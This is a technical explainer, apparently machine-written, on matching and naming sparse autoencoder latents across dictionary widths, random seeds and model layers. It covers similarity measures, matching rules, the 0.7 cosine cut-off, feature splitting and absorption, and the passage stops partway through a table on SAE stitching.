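# Matching and naming sparse autoencoder latents across dictionary widths and model layers

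## What are dictionary latents, and why do different dictionaries contain different ones?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and its entries latents. They treat latents as candidate units of meaning, since one may respond to Arabic script and another to errors in code. Dictionaries of different lengths, or from different layers of the same model, contain different latents. Matching means finding which latents in one dictionary correspond to which in another, if any do. Naming means writing a short description of each latent, ideally one that distinguishes a broad latent from narrower ones that cover parts of the same concept.

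### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and at any layer it contains the contributions of all earlier blocks. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

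The individual numbers in a model's activations rarely correspond to a single property. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes an MLP neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, and that the overlap between directions is tolerable because few properties are present at once.

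An SAE tries to recover those directions. It takes one activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero. This is the encoder, in the form that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give in *A is for Absorption*, with the letters changed:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent and is that latent's activation on the token. The function $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a variant of it. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

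$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one latent's decoder direction, a vector with as many entries as $x$. If only latents 40 and 907 are active on a token, with activations 3 and 0.5, then $\hat{x}$ is three times direction 40 plus half of direction 907 plus the fixed offset $b_{dec}$.

Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping $z$ sparse. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the loss is

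$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

averaged over many tokens, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The squared term is the reconstruction loss. The other term is an L1 penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The length of $d_i$ appears in it to close a loophole: without that factor, training could shrink an activation and lengthen the matching direction, which would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction exactly as it was. Nowhere does the loss mention concepts. Whatever meaning the latents have comes out of the pressure to describe each vector with few parts.

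### What width and sparsity control

Width is the number of latents in a dictionary. Whoever trains the SAE chooses it, so it is not a count of what the model represents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In the largest, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million live ones.

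Sparsity is the number of latents active on one input. Researchers report it as an average, L0, or fix it as an exact count, k. Templeton and colleagues had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. An L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, and it also shrinks the activations that remain, because it penalizes their size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the alternatives. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

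Dictionaries for the same layer can contain different latents for the same concept because they were trained to different sparsity levels (L0). Chanin and colleagues looked for latents that track a token's first letter in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. At low L0, the best latent for a letter tended to fire only on correct tokens but miss many of them. At high L0, it tended to fire on most of the correct tokens but also on many wrong ones.

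A dictionary's width mostly affects how rare a concept can be and still have its own latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and found that common concepts usually had a dedicated latent while rare ones did not. A concept had a 50% chance of a dedicated latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one over the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents to have that chance. The 34M dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them when asked. The dictionary may still have represented the missing boroughs through combinations of other latents.

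Dictionaries with the same width and sparsity can also contain different latents. Each dictionary is trained on activations from one place in the model, so dictionaries for different layers describe different activations. The training text and the random seed that sets the starting weights also affect which latents a dictionary learns.

### Latents and features

A feature is a property that the model represents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, treat it as a function of the text. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the features would include that the text discusses tennis, mentions Novak Djokovic and describes an event in England. A latent is a unit of an SAE trained afterwards, and it may capture a feature, part of one, or a blend of several. Shi and colleagues use separate words because the method has not yet established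 that latents are features. The early papers use "feature" for both, so "feature 1M/887839" in Anthropic's work is a latent in the 1M dictionary.

A wide dictionary can cut a feature into pieces simply because the pieces lower the loss, with no finer structure behind them. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data, a mixture of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with two features by construction. Over most of the range of sparsity penalties, a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. Finding such pieces in a real language model is therefore weak evidence of finer structure by itself, though the test does not show that those pieces are spurious.

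Evidence that a latent captures a feature can come from its activations, its decoder direction or interventions on it. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in the 34M dictionary has all three kinds. Its strongest activations fall almost entirely on references to the bridge, and it is active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Its decoder direction is closer to those of latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio than to those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. When Templeton and colleagues clamped its activation to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Of these results, only the clamping shows how the latent affects the model's output. The same researchers state that a code-error latent's activity on buggy programs does not show that it affects behaviour. They therefore forced that latent on while the model read correct code, and the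 model produced an error message that did not belong there.

### How a latent gets its label

Each latent in a dictionary is an unnamed column of numbers, and a dictionary can have thousands or millions of them, too many for people to describe by hand. The common procedure for labeling them was developed for neurons by Bills and colleagues. Software collects passages on which the latent is active, usually those with the highest activations, and a language model writes a short description of what they share. GPT-4's labels for the first five latents of one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries include "legal terms and court case references", "parts of individual names, especially last names", and an awkward one that combines the number 5 with personal names and some nouns. The same procedure can score a label by using it to predict activations on new text.

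Labels based only on a latent's strongest activations can mislead. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have a single meaning in their strongest examples but turn out to have several when weaker ones are included, so they sampled evenly across the range of activations. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is a mild example, since it also activates more weakly on other bridges and monuments.

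Another weakness, which matters more for comparing latents, is that the labelling model is given passages from only one latent at a time. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent in Pythia that is active only on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowers the model's prediction of a following "s". They found two others that respond to apostrophes, one in words like "we'll" and one in words like "don't". "Apostrophes" would be a fair label for all three, so a reader with only the labels could not tell them apart.

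### Splitting, as researchers first described it

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published the first report of how latents change with dictionary width, and later work still disputes it. They compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents from a one-layer model and called the change they saw feature splitting. Their clearest example was base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, the middle one had three that together seemed to cover the same text, and the largest had many more. Of the three, one favoured letters and another favoured digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found readable text.

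The split latents differed in their effect on predictions as well as in where they fired. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest dictionary, a narrower latent for "the" in writing about machine learning raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra and topology did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that a smaller one returns coarser versions with about the same overall coverage. They added that the refinement was "more complex than a tree", because latents could merge as well as split from one width to the next.

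In 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported the same splitting in a production model. A single "San Francisco" latent in the 1M dictionary becomes two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. The evidence is that the latents' decoder directions lie close together and the texts that activate them have related meanings; it does not include separate interventions on the eleven. In the same neighbourhood, the 4M and 34M dictionaries also contained a group of latents about earthquakes, which splitting cannot account for because the 1M dictionary had nothing comparable nearby. A wider dictionary can thus contain both finer versions of a narrower dictionary's latents and latents for concepts that the narrower one left out.

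*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as a broad unit being approximately the union of several narrower ones that barely overlap. The Base64 example roughly fits this definition, but the merging latents in the 2023 study do not. Peng and colleagues dispute the older suggestion that latents only get more specific as width grows. In their tests on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of width 4,096 had matches in every wider dictionary, up to width 131,072.

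### Parents, children and the missing index

Hierarchy is a relation between concepts, unlike splitting, which compares dictionaries. Two features form a hierarchy when the parent is present whenever the child is, but not the reverse. Chanin and colleagues write this as an implication from child to parent. For example, text about algebra is also about mathematics, but much mathematical text is about something else. Their other standard example has the token "short" as the child and the property of starting with S as the parent. A broad latent and a narrower one are called parent and child latents when their concepts are related in this way.

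In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short", but a latent for that specific word does. Chanin and colleagues named this failure absorption. A general "parent" latent and its more specific "children" may also be in different dictionaries, with the parent in a narrow one and the children in a wide one. Sometimes a dictionary contains the children but no single parent. Another Gemma Scope dictionary, with about 16,000 latents, has one latent for tokens that begin with lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L". Chanin and colleagues do not consider this split a problem for interpretation, because both latents are easy to recognise.

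Current collections are too large for people to match related latents by eye. Gemma Scope alone has more than 400 SAEs, covering three sites in every layer of two models and some layers of a third. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines come in widths of 16k and 262k and in up to three levels of sparsity, for five sizes of Gemma 3. Each dictionary numbers its latents separately and in arbitrary order. The lower-case "l" latent just described is number 7112 in its dictionary, but that number doesn't help anyone find its relatives in another. Labels don't reliably link latents either, because the labelling model wrote each one without access to the other dictionaries. The same concept may be labelled differently in two dictionaries, and eleven latents about San Francisco may have nearly identical labels. Somebody who starts from the "San Francisco" latent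 in the 1M dictionary has to pick out its eleven relatives from some 12 million live candidates in the other dictionary.

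## How can one tell that two latents correspond?

To find the eleven San Francisco latents among 12 million, a researcher needs a score for how similar two latents are and a rule for choosing matches from those scores. Papers differ on both, so two published figures for the share of latents that two dictionaries have in common may not measure the same thing.

### Four measures of likeness

Decoder cosine similarity compares what two latents add to the reconstruction. For latents $i$ and $j$ with decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, it is

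$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions equals 1 when the directions are identical, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Calculating it takes only the weights of the two dictionaries, with no need to choose a text or run the language model. Both directions must lie in the same space, so dictionaries of any width can be compared this way if they were trained on the same layer, but not if they come from models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

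Some researchers, including Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, take the absolute value of the cosine, which counts two opposite directions as a perfect match. The signed cosine seems the better choice because an SAE's activations are never negative, so latents with opposite directions change the reconstruction in opposite ways.

A high decoder cosine does not guarantee that two latents fire on the same inputs. How strongly a latent responds depends on its encoder row, and latents with similar decoder directions can have different encoder rows. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested an extreme case with SAEs for image models. Li copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder rows among the latents but left the decoder directions alone, so every latent and its counterpart in the copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1. Li then removed each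 latent from the image model's activations, did the same with its counterpart, and compared the changes in the model's output. No pair produced changes close enough to pass the paper's test.

Activation correlation compares when, and how strongly, two latents fire. If $z_{i,t}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$ and $\bar z_i$ is its average, then

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (z_{i,t}-\bar z_i)(z_{j,t}-\bar z_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_{i,t}-\bar z_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z_{j,t}-\bar z_j)^2}}$$

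Correlating two latents' activations requires running the same text through the model and both encoders. The result depends on that text, and measuring a latent that rarely activates takes a lot of it. But correlation also works when the latents' directions cannot be compared. Peng and colleagues used it to match two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for embedding models from different companies, whose vectors have 3,072 and 4,096 entries. About 11,000 latents had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with at least 0.5.

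Correlation can also match a latent whose direction is still changing. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs at seven points during the training of two small Pythia models, and matched latents between consecutive points by correlation, with a minimum of 0.5. They focused mainly on a few dozen long-lived latents in each model. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the firing patterns of these latents already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions barely resembled the final ones. Matching by decoder cosine would probably have missed these matches.

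The other two measures use only whether a latent is on or off. Let $T_i$ be the set of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. Jaccard overlap is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

$$J(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i\cup T_j|}$$

Containment divides the same shared count by the number of tokens on which the child fires:

$$C(\text{child in parent})=\frac{|T_{parent}\cap T_{child}|}{|T_{child}|}$$

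Like correlation, Jaccard overlap and containment require activations on the same text, but they only use whether each latent fires on each token. Jaccard overlap and correlation are symmetric, while containment depends on the order of the latents, as does the relation between a parent and a child.

### A true child that a cut-off of 0.7 rejects

Suppose that, over 1,000,000 tokens, a parent latent fires on 1,000, a child latent fires on 200, and both fire on 190. Containment, the share of the child's tokens on which the parent also fires, is 190/200, or 0.95. Jaccard overlap is 190/(1,000 + 200 − 190), or about 0.19.

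For the correlation, replace each activation by 1 when the latent is on and 0 when it is off. With $N$ tokens, $n_p$ and $n_c$ active tokens for parent and child, and $n_{pc}$ tokens on which both fire, the formula for $r$ becomes

$$r=\frac{N\,n_{pc}-n_p\,n_c}{\sqrt{n_p\,n_c\,(N-n_p)(N-n_c)}}=\frac{190{,}000{,}000-200{,}000}{\sqrt{1{,}000\cdot 200\cdot 999{,}000\cdot 999{,}800}}\approx 0.42$$

A researcher who accepts only correlations of 0.7 or more would discard this pair.

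Even if the parent fired on all 200 of the child's tokens, the correlation would rise only to about 0.45. When both latents are rare and the parent fires wherever the child does, the on/off correlation is roughly the square root of the ratio of the child's frequency to the parent's, here $\sqrt{200/1{,}000}$. To reach 0.7, the child must fire at least about half as often as the parent. A parent that splits evenly into three children will therefore fail to match any of them at that cut-off, however clean the split is. Correlations that take activation strength into account can differ, and will be higher if the parent fires much more strongly on the child's tokens than on its others.

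The counts say nothing about the decoder cosine. Write $a_p$ and $a_c$ for the directions of a parent and a child, and suppose that the parent is active whenever the child is. Peng and colleagues point out that, for any $\lambda\ge 0$,

$$z_p a_p+z_c a_c=(z_p+\lambda z_c)\,a_p+z_c\,(a_c-\lambda a_p)$$

Both sides are the same vector, and the same latents are active on the same tokens. Only the parent's strength and the child's direction differ. If $a_p$ and $a_c$ are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine between parent and child is 0 on the left and, with $\lambda=1$, about −0.71 on the right. A TopK SAE has the same training loss either way. This is why Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchical features covers the recovery of activations but not of directions.

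Containment can also be high by coincidence when the parent latent is very common. A latent that fires on 95% of all tokens will, on average, fire on 95% of the tokens on which any unrelated latent fires. The usual correction is lift, which divides containment by the share of all tokens on which the parent fires. In the earlier example, the parent fires on 0.1% of tokens, so the lift is 0.95/0.001, or 950, and coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

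### From scores to matches

Suppose a narrow dictionary has one parent latent, P, and a wide one has three children, C1, C2 and C3, whose similarities to P are 0.82, 0.78 and 0.74. The cut-off is 0.7, and no other latent comes close to any of the four. The common matching rules give different matches among these latents.

| Rule | How it works | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, narrow to wide | Each narrow latent takes its most similar wide latent | P–C1 |
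| Nearest neighbour, wide to narrow | Each wide latent takes its most similar narrow latent, so several can share one (many-to-one) | C1–P, C2–P, C3–P |
| One-to-one maximum matching | No latent may appear in two pairs; the procedure looks for the most pairs or the highest total similarity | P with one child |
| Exclusive matching | A pair counts only if neither latent has another candidate above the cut-off | No match |

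Only nearest-neighbour matching from the wide dictionary to the narrow one links a parent to all of its children. It still allows each child only one parent, which is too strict for a latent that narrows two broader ones, such as a latent for French algebra textbooks. Keeping every pair above the cut-off removes that limit but also lets in more accidental links.

One-to-one matching became common because it suits a different question, whether two dictionaries of equal width contain the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They required a good method to treat a shuffled copy of an SAE as identical to the original. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Song and colleagues extend the idea to dictionaries of unequal width.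 Their score is the average absolute cosine of the best pairing, with as many pairs as the narrower dictionary has latents. Matching a dictionary of 4,096 latents to one of 131,072 therefore leaves 126,976 latents without a partner, regardless of what they respond to.

When two dictionaries are equally wide, the choice of matching rule hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents with nearest neighbours as with the Hungarian algorithm. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a Jaccard overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two rules matched. Peng and colleagues compared pairs of equally wide dictionaries trained on different text and found matches for 26–59% of directions with one-to-one maximum matching and 25–57% with exclusive matching, so few latents had more than one serious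 candidate. These results don't carry over to matching a narrow dictionary with a wide one, where researchers are looking for parents with several candidates.

A latent can also be matched to a group of latents. Li notes that one-to-one matching cannot follow a latent that has split, and tests two kinds of replacement. The first is a sum of at most eight latents from the other dictionary, chosen one at a time to bring the sum as close as possible to the original latent's contribution. The second is a fitted weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary. Both need activations as well as weights, and a weighted sum over thousands of latents may reproduce the contribution even if none of them is a recognisable child of the original.

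### What a change of random seed does by itself

Attributing a missing match to width requires knowing how many matches go missing when width stays the same. Paulo and Belrose measured this by training two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in random seed.

Paulo and Belrose matched the latents twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder row. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, and 42% of latents met this standard. They then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds and compared all nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents trained on an MLP in the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared.

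Later studies report higher figures, partly because they use looser criteria. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted a match whenever the decoder cosine reached 0.7, with no condition on the encoder. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, but this is an average cosine over all matched pairs, so it cannot be compared with a share of latents such as 42%.

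The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is more reproducible. On artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, Song and colleagues recovered the directions far better with a TopK SAE (0.97) than with a standard one (0.63). On real activations, however, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues did too, and their L1 dictionaries had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The results on real activations are the better guide, because Song and colleagues matched the SAE's width and sparsity to the true number of directions, which nobody can do for a language model.

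Dictionaries of different width normally differ in seed as well, and some latents will lack a match for that reason alone, so a comparison across widths needs a comparison between seeds as its baseline. Suppose 42% of a dictionary's latents have a match in a dictionary of the same width trained from another seed, and 35% have one in a dictionary twice as wide. The wider dictionary lacks a match for 65% of the latents, but width accounts for only about seven points of that. This calculation requires training the second seed for the same layer and sparsity, and scoring it by the same measure, matching rule and cut-off.

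Differences caused by the seed alone are probably greatest where splitting matters most, among the rare latents of wide dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds shrinks as dictionaries get wider. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire on about 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Wider dictionaries contain more rare latents, and a child latent by definition fires no more often than its parent. A child that appears in one wide dictionary may therefore be missing from the next only because the seed changed.

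Two SAEs can capture the same information even when some of their latents don't match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different seeds lie in largely the same low-dimensional region, which each run divides up differently. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in a shared plane. Trained SAEs found that plane, but a given latent within it reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In such a region, a researcher can compare the space that a group of latents covers, but not individual latents.

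SAEs in a public collection may share a seed, which can hide the problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains why Balagansky and colleagues got good results when they matched whole layers of Gemma 2 by permutation. Dictionaries that share a seed may resemble each other more than independently trained ones, so the 42% figure is not a safe baseline for them.

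### Where the 0.7 cut-off comes from

Paulo and Belrose chose a cosine cut-off of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder after plotting the share of matched latents against the cut-off. The cosines of matched pairs formed a high cluster and a low cluster. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder gave a latent the same partner, and 0.33 where they gave different partners.

Peng and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose for the 0.7 threshold, but drop the encoder condition and apply the threshold to activation correlations as well as decoder directions. They find that about 70% of latents persist in every wider dictionary when matched by decoder direction (72.6% for one embedding model and 69.4% for the other). When matched by activation correlation, the shares are 59.7% and 66.4%, respectively. The original choice of 0.7 gives no reason to think the threshold is equally strict on both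 scales.

Gerasimov and colleagues use a decoder cosine cut-off of 0.7 and credit it to a paper by Leask and colleagues, so papers trace this number to more than one source. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes both the cut-off and the many-to-one rule from Gerasimov and colleagues. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of latents with any decoder cosine above 0.7 separately from the share that also meets the encoder condition, which makes its figures easier to compare with those of other papers.

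A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space with 768 dimensions, the size of Pythia-160M's vectors, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.7 is strong evidence that a match is not an accident. It is weak evidence that two latents are interchangeable. Li gives a formula for how far apart the contributions of two latents are, relative to the size of the first:

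$$\text{error}=1+r^2-2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. Even if two latents fire identically ($\rho=1$, $r=1$), a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. Li accepts an error of at most 0.25, which requires a decoder cosine of at least about 0.87. The rule Li fitted to predict which pairs would have the same effect on the model's output has cut-offs of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

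Only 12% to 70% of Li's one-to-one matches passed the test on the output, depending on the model, layer and width. These numbers may not transfer to language models, since Li tested image models and the bound of 0.25 is a choice. Still, the gap between 0.7 and 0.96 suggests that a decoder match at 0.7 should not replace evidence from interventions.

Some conclusions hold when the cut-off changes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising the cut-off lowered the share of stable latents but left the ranking of SAE types the same. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and hardly any of those latents were stable across seeds over a wide range of cut-offs. A control like this shows how many latents match by chance at a given cut-off, and it requires only another training run.

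### Why containment alone does not prove narrowing

Containment is the natural measure for a parent and child, and it gave 0.95 in the example where correlation failed. But it shows only that the parent tends to be active when the child is, which can happen even when the child's concept is not a kind of the parent's. For example, a latent that fires throughout legal documents would contain a latent for the word "hereby", although "hereby" is not a type of legal document.

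In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues linked a broader latent to a narrower one when the narrower one's active tokens fell largely within the broader one's. They set the cut-off so that chance would produce at most about ten links, and required each link to reappear in at least 80% of 30 resamples of the text. They also required a lift above 2, but the formula in the paper divides by the narrower latent's frequency as well as the broader one's. Taken literally, it would let two unrelated latents pass the lift test whenever the narrower one fires on fewer than half of all tokens. This may only be a notation error, and the other conditions still apply.

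They then compared the eight tokens that activated each latent most strongly. They called a link taxonomic if its two latents shared at least four of these tokens, and predictive otherwise. In a predictive link, the broad latent's activity helps predict where the narrow one fires, but the two don't respond to the same thing. Of the 916 links in the part of the graph that descends from the long-lived latents, 99.6% were predictive, compared with 95.2% of 3,409 other links. Removing the 50 most common tokens changed the share by less than 0.3 percentage points.

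For example, the top latent in one of their hierarchies is for words that open a sentence and frame it, such as "If", "However" and "Following". Below it are latents for dashed lists, past-tense verbs such as "played" and "crowned", and fragments around slashes. The researchers count only three of the broad latents directly beneath the top one as narrowing its meaning. The rest are there because of where they tend to occur.

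The 99.6% figure is probably too high, because the test is hard for a genuine parent to pass. A parent has only eight top tokens, so if its children have no top tokens in common, at most two of them can each share four with it, and any others will count as predictive. A mathematics latent whose strongest tokens are "theorem" and "proof" might share none with a latent for "quotient" and "subgroup", although algebra is part of mathematics. The dictionaries are also rough. Stecher and colleagues trained each one on at most a few hundred thousand tokens, compared with eight billion for Paulo and Belrose, and some of the narrow latents have top tokens with no visible theme.

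The result is also limited to fairly common latents, because they kept only those that fire on at least 0.5% of their 20,000-token sample, or 100 tokens. The parent in the worked example fires on 0.1% of tokens, so it would not have qualified. The very specific children that appear in wide dictionaries were mostly excluded too.

In Pythia-410M, the median absolute decoder cosine of linked latents was 0.43, which is 4.3 times the median for unlinked pairs from the same layers and 45 times the median for random pairs. Linked latents therefore tend to be related in direction as well as in firing, even if few of them are parent and child in meaning. Most linked pairs would also fall below a decoder cosine cut-off of 0.7.

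Absorption can make a true child look unrelated by containment, just as frequent co-occurrence can make an unrelated latent look like a child. In the Gemma Scope dictionary whose S latent does not fire on "short", the containment of the "short" latent in the S latent is close to zero, although every instance of "short" starts with S.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* formalizes the same caution. It treats each latent as the set of inputs that activate it and orders groups of latents by which sets contain which. The resulting hierarchy describes the dictionary's activations and may not match the one people would draw, because two human concepts can fall within the same smallest activation region, which makes them indistinguishable. To show that a child narrows its parent, a researcher also has to show that the inputs that activate the child have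 the parent's property, and that some further condition separates them from the parent's other inputs.

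## What happens to a latent when the dictionary is made wider?

When a dictionary is made wider, a latent from the narrow dictionary may persist, meaning that the wide one has a latent with nearly the same direction and the same active tokens. It may also split, as the San Francisco latent did, or lose some of its tokens to a child through absorption. The wide dictionary may also add latents for concepts that the narrow one left out, such as the earthquake latents near the San Francisco latents.

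Latents from a narrow dictionary can also combine in a wider one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary could have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A dictionary with nine latents could have one per combination, so a blue square would activate only one. Training favours the wider dictionary because it is sparser, although it represents no new colours or shapes.

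### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues devised SAE stitching to separate latents that add information from latents that repackage it. Two SAEs for the same layer reconstruct the same vectors, so a researcher can mix terms from their two sums. If $A$ is a set of latents from the narrow dictionary and $B$ a set from the wide one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}=\alpha\, b+(1-\alpha)\,b'+\sum_{i\in A} z_i d_i+\sum_{j\in B} z'_j d'_j,\qquad \alpha=\frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}$$

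Primed symbols belong to the wide dictionary, and $b$ and $b'$ are the two decoders' fixed offsets. Nothing is retrained, and each latent keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same tokens as before. The measure of success is the mean squared reconstruction error (MSE).

Adding one wide latent to the complete narrow dictionary can lower or raise the reconstruction error. Suppose the narrow dictionary reconstructs an input perfectly except for one part, $z\,d'$, where $d'$ is the unit-length direction of a wide latent, and one narrow latent with a cosine of $c$ with $d'$ reconstructs as much of that part as a single direction can. The squared error is then $z^2(1-c^2)$. If the wide latent is added with activation $z$, the two latents together overshoot, and the squared error becomes $z^2c^2$. With $c=0.3$ the error falls from $0.91z^2$ to $0.09z^2$, but with $c=0.9$ it rises from $0.19z^2$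 to $0.81z^2$. The two errors are equal when $c=1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$.

Real dictionaries behave much like this simple case. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They inserted the latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary one at a time into the 768-latent one. Latents whose highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower the reconstruction error, and the rest tended to raise it. Based on this result, they set a cut-off of 0.7 and call a wide latent novel if its highest cosine similarity is below the cut-off, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

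The cut-off does not carry over from one model to another. When the same researchers compared dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, adding wide latents to the narrow dictionary went from improving reconstruction to worsening it at a cosine of about 0.4. One possible reason is that several narrow latents can together reconstruct part of one wide latent's contribution. Three perpendicular narrow latents, each with a cosine of 0.41 to the wide one, can reconstruct half of it, and at that point adding the wide latent neither helps nor harms. Applying a cut-off of 0.7 to Gemma Scope would therefore classify many latents as novel even though they do not improve the narrow dictionary.

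Reconstruction latents are swapped in rather than added, because adding them would make the dictionary represent the same thing twice. Leask and colleagues draw a graph with the narrow latents on one side and the wide ones on the other, and link every pair whose cosine exceeds the cut-off. They then swap each connected group as a whole. In the earlier example of a parent P with three close children, all three children would replace P. Unlike the matching rules that allow each child one parent, this graph can link a wide latent to several narrow ones, which are then removed together.

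### From 768 latents to 1,536

Of the 1,536 latents in the wider GPT-2 dictionary, 657 are novel by the 0.7 rule, meaning they have no close match in the narrow dictionary. The other 879 are reconstruction latents. The narrow dictionary has only 768 latents, so some of them must have more than one close match. Still, novel latents account for most of the increase in width, 657 of 768, and reconstruction latents account for the other 111.

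Some of the 657 latents counted as novel would look novel even without widening. Leask and colleagues report that 94% of latents are reconstruction latents when the two GPT-2 dictionaries have the same size, which leaves about 6%, or roughly 90 latents in a dictionary of 1,536. That 94% is much higher than the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between dictionaries trained with different seeds, but they used a stricter test and far wider TopK dictionaries.

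One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the 768-latent dictionary have a decoder cosine of only about 0.3 with it. Leask and colleagues compared the errors of both dictionaries on inputs where this latent is active and on inputs where it is not:

| Dictionary | MSE, latent inactive | MSE, latent active | Difference |
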